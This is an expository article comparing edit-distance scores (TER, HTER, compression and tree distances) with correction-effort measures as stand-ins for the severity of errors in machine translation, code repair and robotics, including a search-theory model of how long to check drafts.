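# Measuring how wrong an output is: distance to the corrected version or effort of correcting it

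## What a correction can tell us about an error

When a machine translation system, a code-writing program or a robot makes a mistake, a person often has to correct it, and the correction provides evidence of how bad the mistake was. This evidence consists of the outputs before and after the correction and a record of the work, such as the time it took. Researchers and companies turn both into scores, largely because people correct the mistakes anyway, whereas asking experts to judge each error costs extra.

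An *outcome measure* is a score that depends only on the original output and its corrected version. The usual one is an edit distance, the smallest number of allowed operations, such as adding or deleting a word, that turns one text or program into the other. A *process measure* is a score that depends on the act of correcting. Examples are the number of keystrokes, minutes or rounds of rework or, with a robot, the number of interventions, when a person takes over or pushes the machine onto another course. Two people who correct the same output to the same text get the same outcome score, even if one needs ten seconds and the other ten minutes.

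A third quantity, *severity*, is the harm to be expected if somebody used the output uncorrected. It depends on who reads the text or runs the program and what they do next, which can't be determined from the edited text or the editing time. Outcome and process measures may still be good stand-ins for severity if worse errors also tend to need more fixing, but that has to be checked against evidence.

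"Process" here means how an output is corrected. In work on training language models, the "process" in "process supervision" is instead the reasoning steps a model takes to reach its answer.

### Two bad translations

People have studied corrections longest in translation, where correcting machine output by hand is called post-editing. *Estimating post-editing effort* (Scarton, Forcada and colleagues, 2019) gives two machine translations into English which show that an error can take more effort to correct than another and still do less harm. The first reads "Do buy this product, it's their craziest invention!" but should begin "Do not buy". A post-editor repairs it by adding one word, but a reader who trusts the uncorrected sentence gets the opposite of the writer's advice. The second reads "Six-hours battery, 30 minutes to full charge last." Correcting it takes at least five word-level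 edits, but most readers will work out that the battery lasts six hours and recharges fully in half an hour.

By edit distance, the battery sentence is therefore at least five times worse, but nearly anyone asked about harm would rank the two the other way round. *Critical error categories and examples*, Specia's guidelines for professional translators who were labelling errors, includes almost the same case. Translating "Don't buy this product!" as "Do buy this product!" counts as a critical error, while awkward but understandable style does not. The guidelines include other small edits with large consequences, such as a meeting at 8am that becomes a meeting at 8pm. They also include a translation that turns 0 Celsius into 32 Fahrenheit, which changes both the number and the unit but is not a critical error, because the temperature is the same.

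It is less clear how the two sentences would compare on a process measure such as correction time. Typing "not" takes a second, but noticing that it is missing may take longer, because "Do buy this product" is good English and only a comparison with the source text exposes the mistake. The error in the battery sentence is obvious at a glance. Correction time may therefore rank the two errors differently from edit distance, and neither ranking need match their severity.

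The severity of an error also depends on how the text will be used. Scarton and colleagues borrow a distinction between translation for dissemination, which will be published, and translation for assimilation, which is for a reader who only wants the message. O'Brien (2022) notes in *How to deal with errors in machine translation* that an error may not need fixing at all if the reader wants only the gist. The battery sentence is close to harmless for such a reader, but it would look bad on the maker's own website. Its distance from the corrected version is the same in both cases, so edit distance can reflect the difference in severity only if the people correcting the text know its use and edit accordingly.

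### Three kinds of effort

The standard division of correction effort comes from Krings (2001), who studied post-editors at work. He separated temporal effort (the time a correction takes), technical effort (the physical editing actions) and cognitive effort (the thinking).

Temporal effort is the easiest to record and the most closely related to financial cost. Since longer sentences take longer to edit, Scarton and colleagues divide the editing time by the number of words in the machine's sentence. The measure is less reliable when editors pause in the middle of a sentence, because the recorded time doesn't distinguish a break from a hard problem.

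Researchers measure technical effort with software that logs keystrokes. Alvarez-Vidal and Oliver (2023), in *Assessing MT with measures of PE effort*, list four actions (insertions, deletions, replacements and movements) and note that the last two are combinations of deletions and insertions. An easier method is to compare the machine's text with the final one, without logging. The common score for this is HTER, roughly the number of word edits between a machine translation and its corrected version, divided by the length of the corrected version. By the definitions above, HTER is an outcome measure because it needs only the two texts, though much of the literature classes it as a measure of effort. The distinction matters because, as Alvarez-Vidal and Oliver point out, such a comparison misses anything the editor typed and then changed again.

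Nunes Vieira (2017), in *Cognitive effort and different task foci in post-editing of machine translation*, states that no direct measure of cognitive effort exists, so researchers infer it from pauses in typing, how often and how long the eyes rest on the text, or the editor's own rating of the strain. Krings had people think aloud while they worked, but according to *Eye-Tracking as a Measure of Cognitive Effort for Post-Editing of Machine Translation*, he found that they worked roughly 30% faster when they didn't have to.

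Nunes Vieira avoided this problem by using two groups. Nineteen people post-edited two news articles in front of an eye tracker and rated their mental effort from 1 to 9 after each sentence. A separate group, nine of whom he kept in the analysis, edited the same articles while thinking aloud. The passages that took the first group more effort were the ones where the second group talked about grammar and word choice. He found no such link for thoughts about the real-world use of the text. The study was small and did not measure severity, but it gives some reason to doubt that editors think hardest where the consequences are worst.

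The three kinds of effort also do not always increase together. An editor who checks a sentence against the source and leaves it alone has spent time and thought but typed nothing. Alvarez-Vidal and Oliver cite research that found only weak correlations among the three, although the eye-tracking chapter reports a strong one between editing time and the number of times the eyes came to rest. A result about editing time may therefore not apply to the number of keystrokes.

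### Rating quality and severity directly

Testing whether any of these scores tracks severity requires a separate estimate of severity that does not come from the correction, which in practice means asking people. Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, distinguish holistic methods, in which a rater judges the whole text, from analytic ones, in which a rater finds and counts particular errors.

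The main holistic method is direct assessment (DA), a rating of a translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *MLQE-PE*, a dataset of translations with both ratings and corrections, gave their raters a description for each stretch of the scale:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | an incorrect translation |
| 11–29 | a few correct keywords, but a different overall meaning |
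| 30–50 | major mistakes |
| 51–69 | understandable, with typos or grammatical errors |
| 70–90 | closely preserves the meaning |
| 91–100 | perfect |

Three professional translators scored each sentence. If their scores differed by more than 30 points, the team replaced the most divergent score with a new translator's. Because some raters are harsher than others, the team then converted every score to a z-score by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. For example, a 50 becomes −2 if the rater averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10, but 0 if the rater averages 50. The final score is the mean of the z-scores.

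Going by the descriptions, "Do buy this product" probably belongs below 30 and the battery sentence somewhere between 51 and 69, which matches their severity. Fomicheva and colleagues found the same pattern in real sentences. In one, a man in a cage enjoys rubbing the rusted bars, but the Chinese translation has him rubbing a rusted pub. Raters gave the translation 33, though its HTER was only 0.33. They gave 73 to the translation of another sentence, about two fighters who knock each other out, but its HTER was 1.00, meaning that it took as many edits as there were words in the corrected version. The translation was literal but correct, and the post-editor had changed it to read better.

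DA still measures how well a translation preserves meaning, which is close to severity but not the same. MQM, the analytic scheme that Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt introduced, comes closer. Experts mark each error, assign it a type (such as mistranslation, omission or grammar) and grade its severity, which W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines by the error's effect on the usability of the text. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes the four grades in the current version. A minor error has a limited effect on usability or reliability, while a major error seriously affects them. A critical error makes the whole content unfit for its purpose or carries a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm. The neutral grade covers matters of preference and carries no penalty.

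Each grade has a weight, by default 1 for minor, 5 for major and 25 for critical. The basic score adds up the weights of all the errors (with an optional extra weight for the type of error) and sets the total against the length of the text:

score = 100 × (1 − total penalty / number of words)

A thousand-word text whose only fault is one critical error scores 97.5. Lommel and colleagues mention that a client who wants technical help translated might tolerate 28 penalty points per thousand words, so this text would pass on points alone. Many organisations add a rule that a single critical error fails the text, in effect accepting that some harms should not be measured by adding up penalties.

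The weights for minor, major and critical errors are conventions, and they vary considerably. An older recommendation was 1, 10 and 100. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) started from it in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, whose version became a standard one in research. They dropped the critical grade because its meaning depends so much on context, kept minor errors at 1, and tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors. They settled on 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of translation systems with the ability to tell the systems apart. That is a sensible reason, but it is not evidence that a major error does five times the harm of a minor one. *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs*, a survey by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2024), gives 1, 5 and 10, and the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation uses 50, 150 and 1,500 in *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024).

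Suppose a rater gives the missing "not" the highest available grade and marks five minor errors in the battery sentence. The penalties are then as follows.

| Weights | Missing "not" | Battery sentence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older MQM recommendation | 100 | 5 | 20 to 1 |
| European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation | 1,500 | 250 | 6 to 1 |
| Lommel and colleagues, 2024 | 25 | 5 | 5 to 1 |
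| Zhao and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 2 to 1 |
| Freitag and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 1 to 1 |

The two sentences tie under the weights most common in research. Whether a study finds that an outcome measure agrees with "MQM severity" depends partly on the weights it uses.

Ratings also depend on who does the rating. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) compared two MQM campaigns on the same translations into German. One group of experts marked 0.53 errors per segment (a sentence or short passage) and the other marked 3.37, a gap that Kocmi and colleagues attribute mainly to the annotators. Both groups called a third of their errors major, so they agreed far better on the mix of severities than on the number of errors. Lommel and colleagues go further and argue that such disagreement is inherent in language, and that a quality score for a single sentence makes no sense whatever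 the method. Even if they are only partly right, some of the mismatch in any sentence-by-sentence comparison of ratings with corrections will be noise in the ratings.

The other constraint is cost, since Kocmi and colleagues estimate that MQM can be up to about ten times as expensive per segment as a direct rating. They propose a compromise, error span annotation (ESA), in which the rater marks errors as minor or major, without classifying them further, and then scores the segment from 0 to 100. Both methods are in current use, and *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic scorer trained at Google to predict both MQM and ESA scores. Locating the errors was harder for machines than predicting the scores. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that at the 2025 round of WMT, the field's annual evaluation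 campaign, the best automatic raters reached 9–13% on a measure of how well they located errors, while human annotators reached only 47%.

### The two questions

Ratings are imperfect, but we can use them to test whether the distance to the corrected version or the effort of correcting it better tracks an error's severity. The answer may differ between translation, code and robotics, since a missing word, a faulty line of code and a bad arm movement cause damage in different ways.

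The two kinds of measure may also differ in how easily they can be exploited once people or AI systems gain from a good score. A measure can track severity well until someone has a reason to influence it. Suppose a translation company earns a bonus for low correction figures and tells its post-editors that it would like fewer changes. If one of them leaves "Do buy this product" uncorrected, the edit distance is zero and the editing time is a few seconds of reading, but the customer still buys the product.

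## How the distance to a corrected output is calculated

Every edit distance depends on which operations count as an edit, how much weight each one gets, and which corrected version is the target. Most scores in use build on the same method, which finds the set of edits with the lowest total weight that turns one sequence into another.

### Counting single edits

The basic method is the Levenshtein distance, which the mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced in 1965. Each insertion, deletion or replacement of one symbol adds 1 to the distance. The symbols can be characters or whole words.

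Trying every possible series of edits would take far too long. A technique called dynamic programming avoids this by solving small versions of the problem first and reusing the answers. Let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of turning the first i words of the machine's sentence into the first j words of the corrected one. D(i, 0) is i, because all i words have to go, and D(0, j) is j. Every other value is the smallest of three numbers:

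- D(i−1, j−1), plus 1 if the two words differ (keep or replace the word)
- D(i−1, j) + 1 (delete a word)
- D(i, j−1) + 1 (insert a word)

Here is the full calculation for the first few words of the sentence that is missing its "not". The rows are the machine's words and the columns are the corrected words.

| | (start) | Do | not | buy | this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
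| Do | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| buy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| this | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The distance is the number in the bottom right corner, 1, for the insertion of "not". Dividing a word-level distance by the number of words in the reference gives the word error rate, the standard score in speech recognition. The word error rate suits translation less well because, as Snover, Madnani and colleagues (2009) point out in *Fluency, Adequacy, or HTER?*, a foreign sentence has many correct translations, which differ in word order as well as word choice. If a translation puts a phrase in a different place than the reference does, the word error rate counts an edit for nearly every word in the phrase.

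### Moving phrases with TER

Translation edit rate (TER) deals with this by adding a fourth operation, the shift, which moves a run of neighbouring words to another place in the sentence. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) counts every edit as 1, including a shift, however many words the shift moves and however far. Punctuation marks count as words, and a wrong capital letter counts as an edit.

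TER = number of edits / average number of words in the reference translations

If there are several references, the number of edits is the number needed to reach the closest one.

In one example, the output is "this week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times", and the 13-word reference is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times".

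1. Find the word-level distance without any shifts. It is 6: five replacements at the beginning and the insertion of "American".
2. Try the possible shifts and make the one that reduces this distance most. Moving "this week" to after "denied" reduces it from 6 to 3.
3. Repeat until no shift reduces the distance. In this sentence no other shift helps.
4. Add the number of shifts to the distance that remains. One shift, two replacements ("the" by "Saudi" and "Saudis" by "Arabia") and one insertion ("American") make 4 edits.

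TER is therefore 4/13, or 31%. Without the shift it would be 6/13, or 46%.

To save time, the program considers a shift only if the moved words would exactly match the reference words at their new position and don't already match where they are. It also makes shifts that reduce the distance by only 1, even though the shift itself counts as one edit and so leaves the total unchanged. Snover and colleagues kept these shifts because the resulting alignment looked more correct and often led to a slightly lower total after further steps.

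### Why the exact minimum is hard to find

The search for shifts is greedy, so it takes the best shift available at each step and never undoes it. The result can be higher than the true minimum, which makes the usual definition of TER as the "fewest" edits only approximately right.

Dynamic programming finds the exact distance for insertions, deletions and replacements because the best way to correct the beginning of a sentence doesn't depend on the rest. This is no longer true when shifts are allowed, since a phrase missing from the beginning may turn up at the end. Shapira and Storer (2002), in *Edit Distance with Move Operations*, proved that computing the distance with shifts is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

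Their proof turns a packing puzzle into a pair of texts. Suppose four parcels of sizes 3, 2, 2 and 1 have to fill two boxes of size 4 exactly. Write each parcel as a run of the letter a after a # sign, and put a $ sign at the front for each box:

`$$#aaa#aa#aa#a`

The target text has both boxes full, with the # signs left over:

`aaaa$aaaa$####`

Four moves are enough here, one for each parcel, because 3 + 1 and 2 + 2 both make 4. With parcels of sizes 3, 3 and 2, no arrangement would fill the boxes, so at least one run would have to be split and three moves would not be enough. A fast method for finding the smallest number of edits would therefore also solve every packing puzzle of this kind, and such puzzles are known to be hard.

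Even for sentences of ordinary length, an exact distance with block moves can be impractical to calculate. Leusch, Ueffing and Ney (2006), in *CDER*, found that this happened beyond 20 words, while the reference translations in their test data averaged about 30. They therefore relaxed the problem so that each word of the reference must still be accounted for exactly once, but a word of the machine's output can be used several times or not at all. This relaxed distance can be calculated exactly and quickly, but it no longer penalises output that is too long, so they also tried adding a separate length penalty.

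### Changing the target: from TER to HTER

Three of the four edits in the Saudi example don't correct errors. The output was fluent and, apart from the missing "American", meant the same as the reference. The translator who wrote the reference had chosen different words. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu built a tool for recording all the acceptable translations of a sentence and found that ordinary sentences have billions. Comparing an output with one of them, or even with four, counts legitimate differences as errors.

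HTER removes most of these by running the same calculation against a corrected version of the output, made by a person who edits the output only until it is fluent and has the right meaning. The Saudi sentence needs only the word "American" inserted, which gives 1/13, or 8%, instead of 31%.

Snover and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 Arabic sentences, each translated into English by two systems. Their annotators spoke only English and worked from four reference translations. The annotators learned which edits TER counts, and their editing tool displayed the current edit count so that they could keep it low. A good correction took 3 to 7 minutes per sentence. Other annotators then checked the results without seeing the machine's output and changed another 0.63 words per sentence on average, mostly to fix small slips such as a wrong tense. This raised the scores slightly, because the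 first group had tended to correct too little.

| Target | Edits per 100 reference words |
|---|---|
| One independent translation | 57.0 |
| The closest of four independent translations | 49.6 |
| A corrected version of the output | 33.5 |

The outputs are the same in every row. About 70% of the drop from 49.6 to 33.5 came from fewer replacements, presumably because annotators accepted synonyms that the references didn't contain. More experienced annotators in an earlier pilot had cut the edit rate by half instead of a third. In the English–Spanish data of Scarton and colleagues, where five professional translators corrected the outputs, the average also fell by about half, from 0.57 to 0.29.

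In the example with the missing "not", the corrected sentence, "Do not buy this product, it's their craziest invention!", has nine words and differs from the machine's version by one insertion, so HTER is 1/9, or about 0.11. If the comma and the exclamation mark count as words, as in the original definition, HTER is 1/11, or about 0.09. Because such choices change the score, papers name their software and its rules for splitting text into words. *Confident but Wrong* (2026), for instance, reports using its tool's default splitting with no further normalisation.

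The HTER of the battery sentence, "Six-hours battery, 30 minutes to full charge last", depends on how the editor corrects it. Turning it into the reference, "The battery lasts 6 hours and it can be fully recharged in 30 minutes", takes 12 edits over 14 words, or 0.86. But an editor who accepts advertising style could write "Six-hour battery, 30 minutes to full charge", which takes two edits over seven words, or 0.29. Scarton and colleagues give a figure of at least five edits, presumably because they assume that the editor wants a complete sentence. How much higher the battery sentence scores than the missing "not" therefore also depends on the editor.

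### How much the corrector matters

Correctors' instructions vary, as do their habits. Under guidelines that NIST, the US standards institute, published for a government evaluation programme, post-editors should make the fewest edits needed to make a translation as meaningful and understandable as the reference. In *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn asked nine professional translators to bring news texts up to full human quality, then calculated HTER from their corrections, although the translators had not tried to keep their changes to a minimum.

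Each translator in their study corrected roughly equal amounts of output from nine translation systems of different quality. Average HTER ranged from 41% for the best system to 50% for the worst, but from 34% to 54% between translators. The score therefore varied more with who corrected the text than with which system produced it. Even the coached annotators in Snover's experiment differed, with averages between 30% and 36%. An HTER of 40% for one system and 45% for another is weak evidence that the first is better unless the same people corrected both, or enough people did for their habits to average out.

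The two studies also divide by different lengths. Snover and colleagues use the average length of the original references, so that annotators can't lower the score by writing long corrections, whereas Sanchez-Torron and Koehn use the length of the corrected text. This matters little when the two lengths are similar, but it is another reason to be careful when comparing HTER figures from different papers.

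When a program makes the corrections, the corrected version may be no better than the original. *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) describes a system that revises its own translations. To tell useful revisions from pointless rewriting, the paper divides the improvement in an automatic quality score by the TER between the old and new versions. In one configuration, the median of this ratio was slightly above zero but the mean was slightly below, because a minority of large edits brought little or no gain. In such cases, a large distance reflects over-editing rather than a bad original.

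### Characters, blocks and program trees

Other scores use different units and operations. Counted in characters, the Levenshtein distance for the missing "not" is 4 (three letters and a space), or 0.07 when divided by the 55 characters of the corrected sentence. Character-based scores penalize a wrong word ending less than word-based scores do, but they depend on spelling, which has little to do with meaning. Changing "8am" to "8pm" counts as 1 edit, while changing "begin" to "start" counts as 5.

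Both kinds of Levenshtein distance are a poor fit for someone who rearranges paragraphs or pastes in text from elsewhere, since a few seconds of work can change hundreds of characters. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, use a score based on file compression:

d(S → T) = LZ(S|T) − LZ(S)

S is the original text, T is the edited one, and S|T is the two joined with a dividing mark between them. LZ is the number of phrases into which the Lempel-Ziv 77 compression method splits a text. Reading from left to right, the method makes each phrase the longest stretch that has already occurred in the text. A character that has not occurred before becomes a phrase by itself. The distance is therefore the number of extra phrases needed to describe the edited text to someone who already has the original.

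For example, swapping the two halves of S = "abcdef" gives T = "defabc". S alone has six phrases, because every letter is new. Adding T brings three more (the dividing mark, "def" and "abc"), so the compression distance is 3. The Levenshtein distance is 6. If the halves were paragraphs of 500 characters each, the compression distance would still be about 3, while the Levenshtein distance would be several hundred. An unchanged text has a compression distance of 2, because it adds only the dividing mark and one long copy.

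The same method can reduce how much pasted text adds to the distance. In one of Devatine and Abraham's experiments, accountants used expert notes to correct a language model's answers. When the researchers added the notes to S, a passage pasted from them counted as about one phrase, and the distance tracked editing time more closely. Computing the exact minimum is again impractical, since Gonen, Shapira and colleagues show in *Edit distance with multiple block operations* that the problem with block moves, copies and deletions is NP-hard. The compression score is a quick approximation of that minimum.

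Programs can be compared as text too, but then a change of layout counts as an edit even if it has no effect on what the program does. A tree edit distance avoids this by comparing the programs' structure. A program is first converted into a tree in which, for example, a comparison such as x < 10 is a node with x and 10 below it. The operations are inserting, deleting and relabelling a node, so changing < to <= costs 1. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Feedback Generation for Competition-Level Code*, use it to evaluate Clef, a tool that repairs entries to programming contests:

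relative repair size = tree edit distance between faulty and repaired program / size of faulty program

On three of the six contest problems tested, programs whose authors had given up needed an average of between 0.15 and 0.26 node edits per node in the faulty program. On the other three, the averages were 0.38, 0.73 and 0.86.

For code, as for translation, the measured distance depends on the choice of target, because a faulty program can usually be fixed in many ways. Shirafuji, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5*, measured character-level distances from beginners' faulty programs to three kinds of correct program. The average was 11.3 to the version the same person eventually submitted, and 37.5 to the most similar correct program in a stored collection. They also had a language model generate 100 candidate repairs for each program and kept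 the closest one that passed all the tests. The average distance to these repairs was 6.8, less than a fifth of the distance to the stored programs. However, the 6.8 covers only the 92% of programs the model repaired, so it probably leaves out some of the hardest.

| Score | Operations | Usually divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Character-level Levenshtein | insert, delete or replace a character | nothing, or text length |
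| Word error rate | insert, delete or replace a word | length of reference |
| TER | the same, plus moving a phrase | average length of references |
| HTER | the same as TER | length of references or of corrected text |
| Compression distance | copy an earlier stretch or add a new character | nothing |
| Tree edit distance | insert, delete or relabel a node | size of faulty program |

A robot's movement has no words or nodes to count, so the equivalent there is a distance between two paths.

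### Why equal weights leave severity out

TER and HTER are special cases of a more general formula:

score = (a × insertions + b × deletions + c × replacements + d × shifts) / number of words

Both set a, b, c and d to 1. Snover and colleagues call the value for shifts "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest that other values might agree better with human ratings. The larger problem for measuring severity is that the formula uses only the number of edits of each type and the length of the text, not which words changed. Inserting "not" therefore gives the same score as inserting "the" into a sentence of the same length, even if the first changes the meaning completely and the second only polishes the sentence. In 2009 Snover and colleagues acknowledged that HTER does not distinguish between a wrong name and a missing article.

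Dividing the number of edits by length also distorts the score. Leaving "not" out of the three-word warning "Do not touch" gives an HTER of 0.33, while leaving it out of a thirty-word safety instruction gives 0.03, even though the second omission is no less dangerous to the reader.

One possible remedy is to learn from human ratings how much each type of edit should count. The 2009 paper does this with TER-Plus, a modified score that also matches synonyms and paraphrases. The researchers adjusted the weights until the scores agreed as closely as possible with ratings of adequacy (whether the meaning comes across) or fluency.

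| Fault in the translation | Cost in TER | Learned from adequacy | Learned from fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing word | 1 | 1.42 | 1.37 |
| Superfluous word | 1 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Wrong word | 1 | 1.71 | 1.81 |
| Phrase in the wrong place | 1 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

The learned weights make sense because a missing word damages the meaning far more than an extra one, and a misplaced phrase damages it little, though it matters more for fluency. But apart from paraphrases, each type of edit has the same weight whatever the words are, so a missing "not" and a missing "the" both have a weight of 1.42.

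Leusch and colleagues made the penalty for a replacement depend on the two words, because swapping a word for a similar one rarely changes the meaning much. They judged similarity by spelling, so replacing "usual" with "unusual" adds a penalty of only 0.29, although it reverses the meaning. A second version, based on how many letters the words share at the beginning, raises that penalty to 0.83 and adds just 0.11 for replacing "talk" with "talks". This handles negative prefixes in English but doesn't help with a missing "not", which is corrected by an insertion rather than a replacement.

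Another approach is to list the kinds of edit that are likely to matter. *LocQE* (2026), which uses corrections to train an automatic quality score for commercial translation, measures the overlap in characters and short word sequences on a scale of 0 to 100, partly because TER is unstable for short texts. It then subtracts 20 points if the reviewer had to change a number, a web address or a term that should have stayed untranslated, since these are serious errors that may barely affect the edit distance. The penalty adds some information about severity, but only for kinds of error that somebody listed in advance, so it would apply to a wrong price but not to "Do buy this product".

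## What theory predicts about the cost of correcting

Much of the work of correcting leaves no trace in the corrected text. A post-editor reads the machine's output, looks for errors, works out how to fix them, makes the changes and checks the result:

cost = reading + finding the error + working out the fix + making the fix + checking the fix

Edit distance depends only on the net result of making the fix. Nearly all the effort of correcting the missing "not" goes into finding the error, while most of the effort for the battery sentence goes into working out the fix and making it.

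In Krings's terms, finding the error and working out the fix are cognitive effort, and making the fix is technical effort. Koponen (2012) notes in *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations* that Krings considered cognitive effort decisive for the total time.

Koponen's data suggest why a translation that needs few edits can still take a lot of reading and searching. She picked out 37 English–Spanish translations that had needed few edits (a TER of 0.33 or less), although professional translators had judged that at least half of the text needed editing. These averaged 40 words and punctuation marks, compared with 19 in translations that had similarly few edits but good ratings. Koponen suggests that length makes it harder to see what needs changing. This evidence is indirect because the translators estimated the effort and nobody measured it.

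### The edits made and the edits needed

Even for making the fix, distance is only a lower limit on the work. Edit distances obey the triangle inequality, as distances on a map do, so going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly:

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

Suppose a log of the editor's work contains n edits, each of which turns one version of the text into the next. The distance between consecutive versions is at most 1, so the distance from the first version to the last is at most n.

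Any edits beyond the distance come from detours and reversals. Suppose an editor inserts "never" before "buy", replaces "never" with "not", changes "craziest" to "wildest" and then changes it back. The editor has made four edits, but the distance is 1. One surplus edit comes from the detour through "never", and the other two cancel each other out. If an editor rewrites a whole sentence and then restores the original, the distance is zero, however many edits that took.

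The inequality holds only if the log and the distance count the same operations. For example, moving a paragraph is one action for the editor but many edits in a character-level distance. TER's greedy search for shifts can also make its count slightly higher than the number of edits the editor made.

### Starting afresh

The effort of correcting an output also has an upper limit, because the corrector can throw it away and start again. Koponen notes that post-editing a poor translation can take more effort than translating from scratch, so a sensible editor gives up on a bad one. The total time is then the time already spent plus the time for the whole task.

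Reviewing a draft before rejecting it can take considerable time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how much time AI assistance saves, quotes figures from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. An expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, so reviewing a draft, rejecting it and starting over takes 513 minutes.

Once correctors start over, the effort of correcting no longer separates bad outputs from worse ones. Complete gibberish may take less effort than a translation that is only slightly too bad to be worth correcting, because the editor can reject it sooner. Edit distance is not limited by the effort of starting over, but for a rewritten text it mostly reflects how differently the editor happened to word the new version. Severity is not limited in this way either, since an error can do harm that far outweighs the effort of redoing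 the work.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) assumes in its main model that a worker who detects an error always redoes the whole task. Correcting a missing word then takes as much effort as correcting a ruined page, so the effort doesn't indicate how serious the error was. Workers in the model also choose whether to use AI. A small difference in how well two people detect errors can lead one to do the task by hand and the other to delegate it, so similar people may have very different work records.

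### How long to look for an error

The time spent finding errors is harder to predict, because the corrector doesn't know whether there are any. Lijo treats this as a search problem. Search theory dates from the Second World War, when Bernard Koopman and his colleagues worked on anti-submarine warfare for the US Navy (Richardson, *Search Theory*, 1986). Koopman later published the mathematics of distributing limited search effort (*The Theory of Search*, 1957).

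In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error that is there within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/k)

where k is the average time it takes to find one. With k = 5, the chance is 63% after 5 minutes, 86% after 10 and 95% after 15.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search*, a guide with the same title as Koopman's paper, derives this formula for a searcher who moves around an area at random. The same argument applies to a reader looking for an error in a text. If we divide the V minutes into n short stretches, the reader has a V/(nk) chance of coming across the error in each one. The chance of missing it every time is (1 − V/(nk))^n, which approaches e^(−V/k) as the stretches get shorter. Returns diminish because a random searcher keeps going back over the same places.

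The rest of the model needs three more quantities:

- q, the probability that the draft contains an error
- R, the minutes needed to repair an error once the corrector has found it
- c, the cost in minutes of an escaped error, which often falls on someone else

A corrector who checks for V minutes can expect a total cost of

V + q × [(1 − e^(−V/k)) × R + e^(−V/k) × c]

which simplifies to

V + qR + q(c − R) × e^(−V/k)

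One more minute of checking adds a minute to the first term and reduces the last term by q(c − R)/k × e^(−V/k). This benefit shrinks as V grows, so the corrector should stop when it has fallen to exactly one minute:

q(c − R)/k × e^(−V/k) = 1

Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V* = k ln(q(c − R)/k)

If q(c − R) is no larger than k, even the first minute of checking doesn't pay, and V* is zero.

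If k = 5, R = 10, c = 600 (an escaped error takes ten hours to sort out) and q = 10%, then q(c − R)/k is 0.1 × 590/5 = 11.8, and V* is 5 × ln 11.8, or about 12.3 minutes. That is long enough to find 92% of the errors. The expected total time is 18.3 minutes per draft, compared with 60 if nobody checks.

### What checking time depends on

Because of the logarithm, checking time grows much more slowly than the stakes. The other values in this table are those of the example.

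| Cost of an escaped error (minutes) | Best checking time (minutes) | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 | 44% |
| 600 | 12.3 | 92% |
| 6,000 | 23.9 | 99.2% |
| 60,000 | 35.5 | 99.9% |

From the second row to the last, the stakes rise a hundredfold but the checking time less than triples. Checking time still rises with the stakes, so it could in principle rank kinds of work by how much is at risk. But a large difference in stakes may change checking time by only a few minutes, and ordinary differences between people could easily hide a gap that small.

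Checking time also depends on how easy errors are to spot. If showing the source text next to the translation cuts k from 5 minutes to 2.5, the best checking time in the example falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and half as many errors escape. Somebody who judged the translation system by correction time alone would wrongly conclude that it had improved.

A more serious problem for measuring the severity of a particular error is that the corrector chooses V before finding anything, using beliefs about q, c, k and R for that kind of task. A draft with a disastrous error therefore gets the same checking time as one with a trivial error or none. The error itself adds only its repair time, which is tiny for a missing "not". Severity affects the time only through c, which is an average over all the errors the corrector thinks possible.

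In the model, the share of drafts with an escaped error is q × e^(−V*/k), which equals k/(c − R) whenever the corrector checks at all. In the example this is 0.85%, whether the original error rate was 10% or 30%. A better machine shortens the checking but does not reduce the share of final texts with errors until its own error rate falls below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worthwhile. Correction time may therefore reflect the quality of the machine's drafts but not the quality of the text that reaches the user.

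### Why over-trust looks efficient

These results assume the corrector knows the error rate. Suppose the true rate is 10% but the corrector believes it is 1%. The best checking time given that belief is 0.8 minutes.

| | Believes 10% (correct) | Believes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking, minutes per draft | 12.34 | 0.83 |
| Repairs, minutes per draft | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Time on the clock | 13.26 | 0.98 |
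| Cost of escaped errors, minutes per draft | 5.08 | 50.85 |
| Total cost | 18.34 | 51.83 |
| Errors found per 1,000 drafts | 92 | 15 |
| Errors escaped per 1,000 drafts | 8 | 85 |

The over-trusting corrector appears to save 12 minutes per draft but actually loses 33.5. In general, believing the error rate to be m times lower than it is costs

k × (m − 1 − ln m)

extra minutes per draft. The k × (m − 1) is the cost of the additional escapes, 45 minutes here, and the k × ln m is the 11.5 minutes of checking saved.

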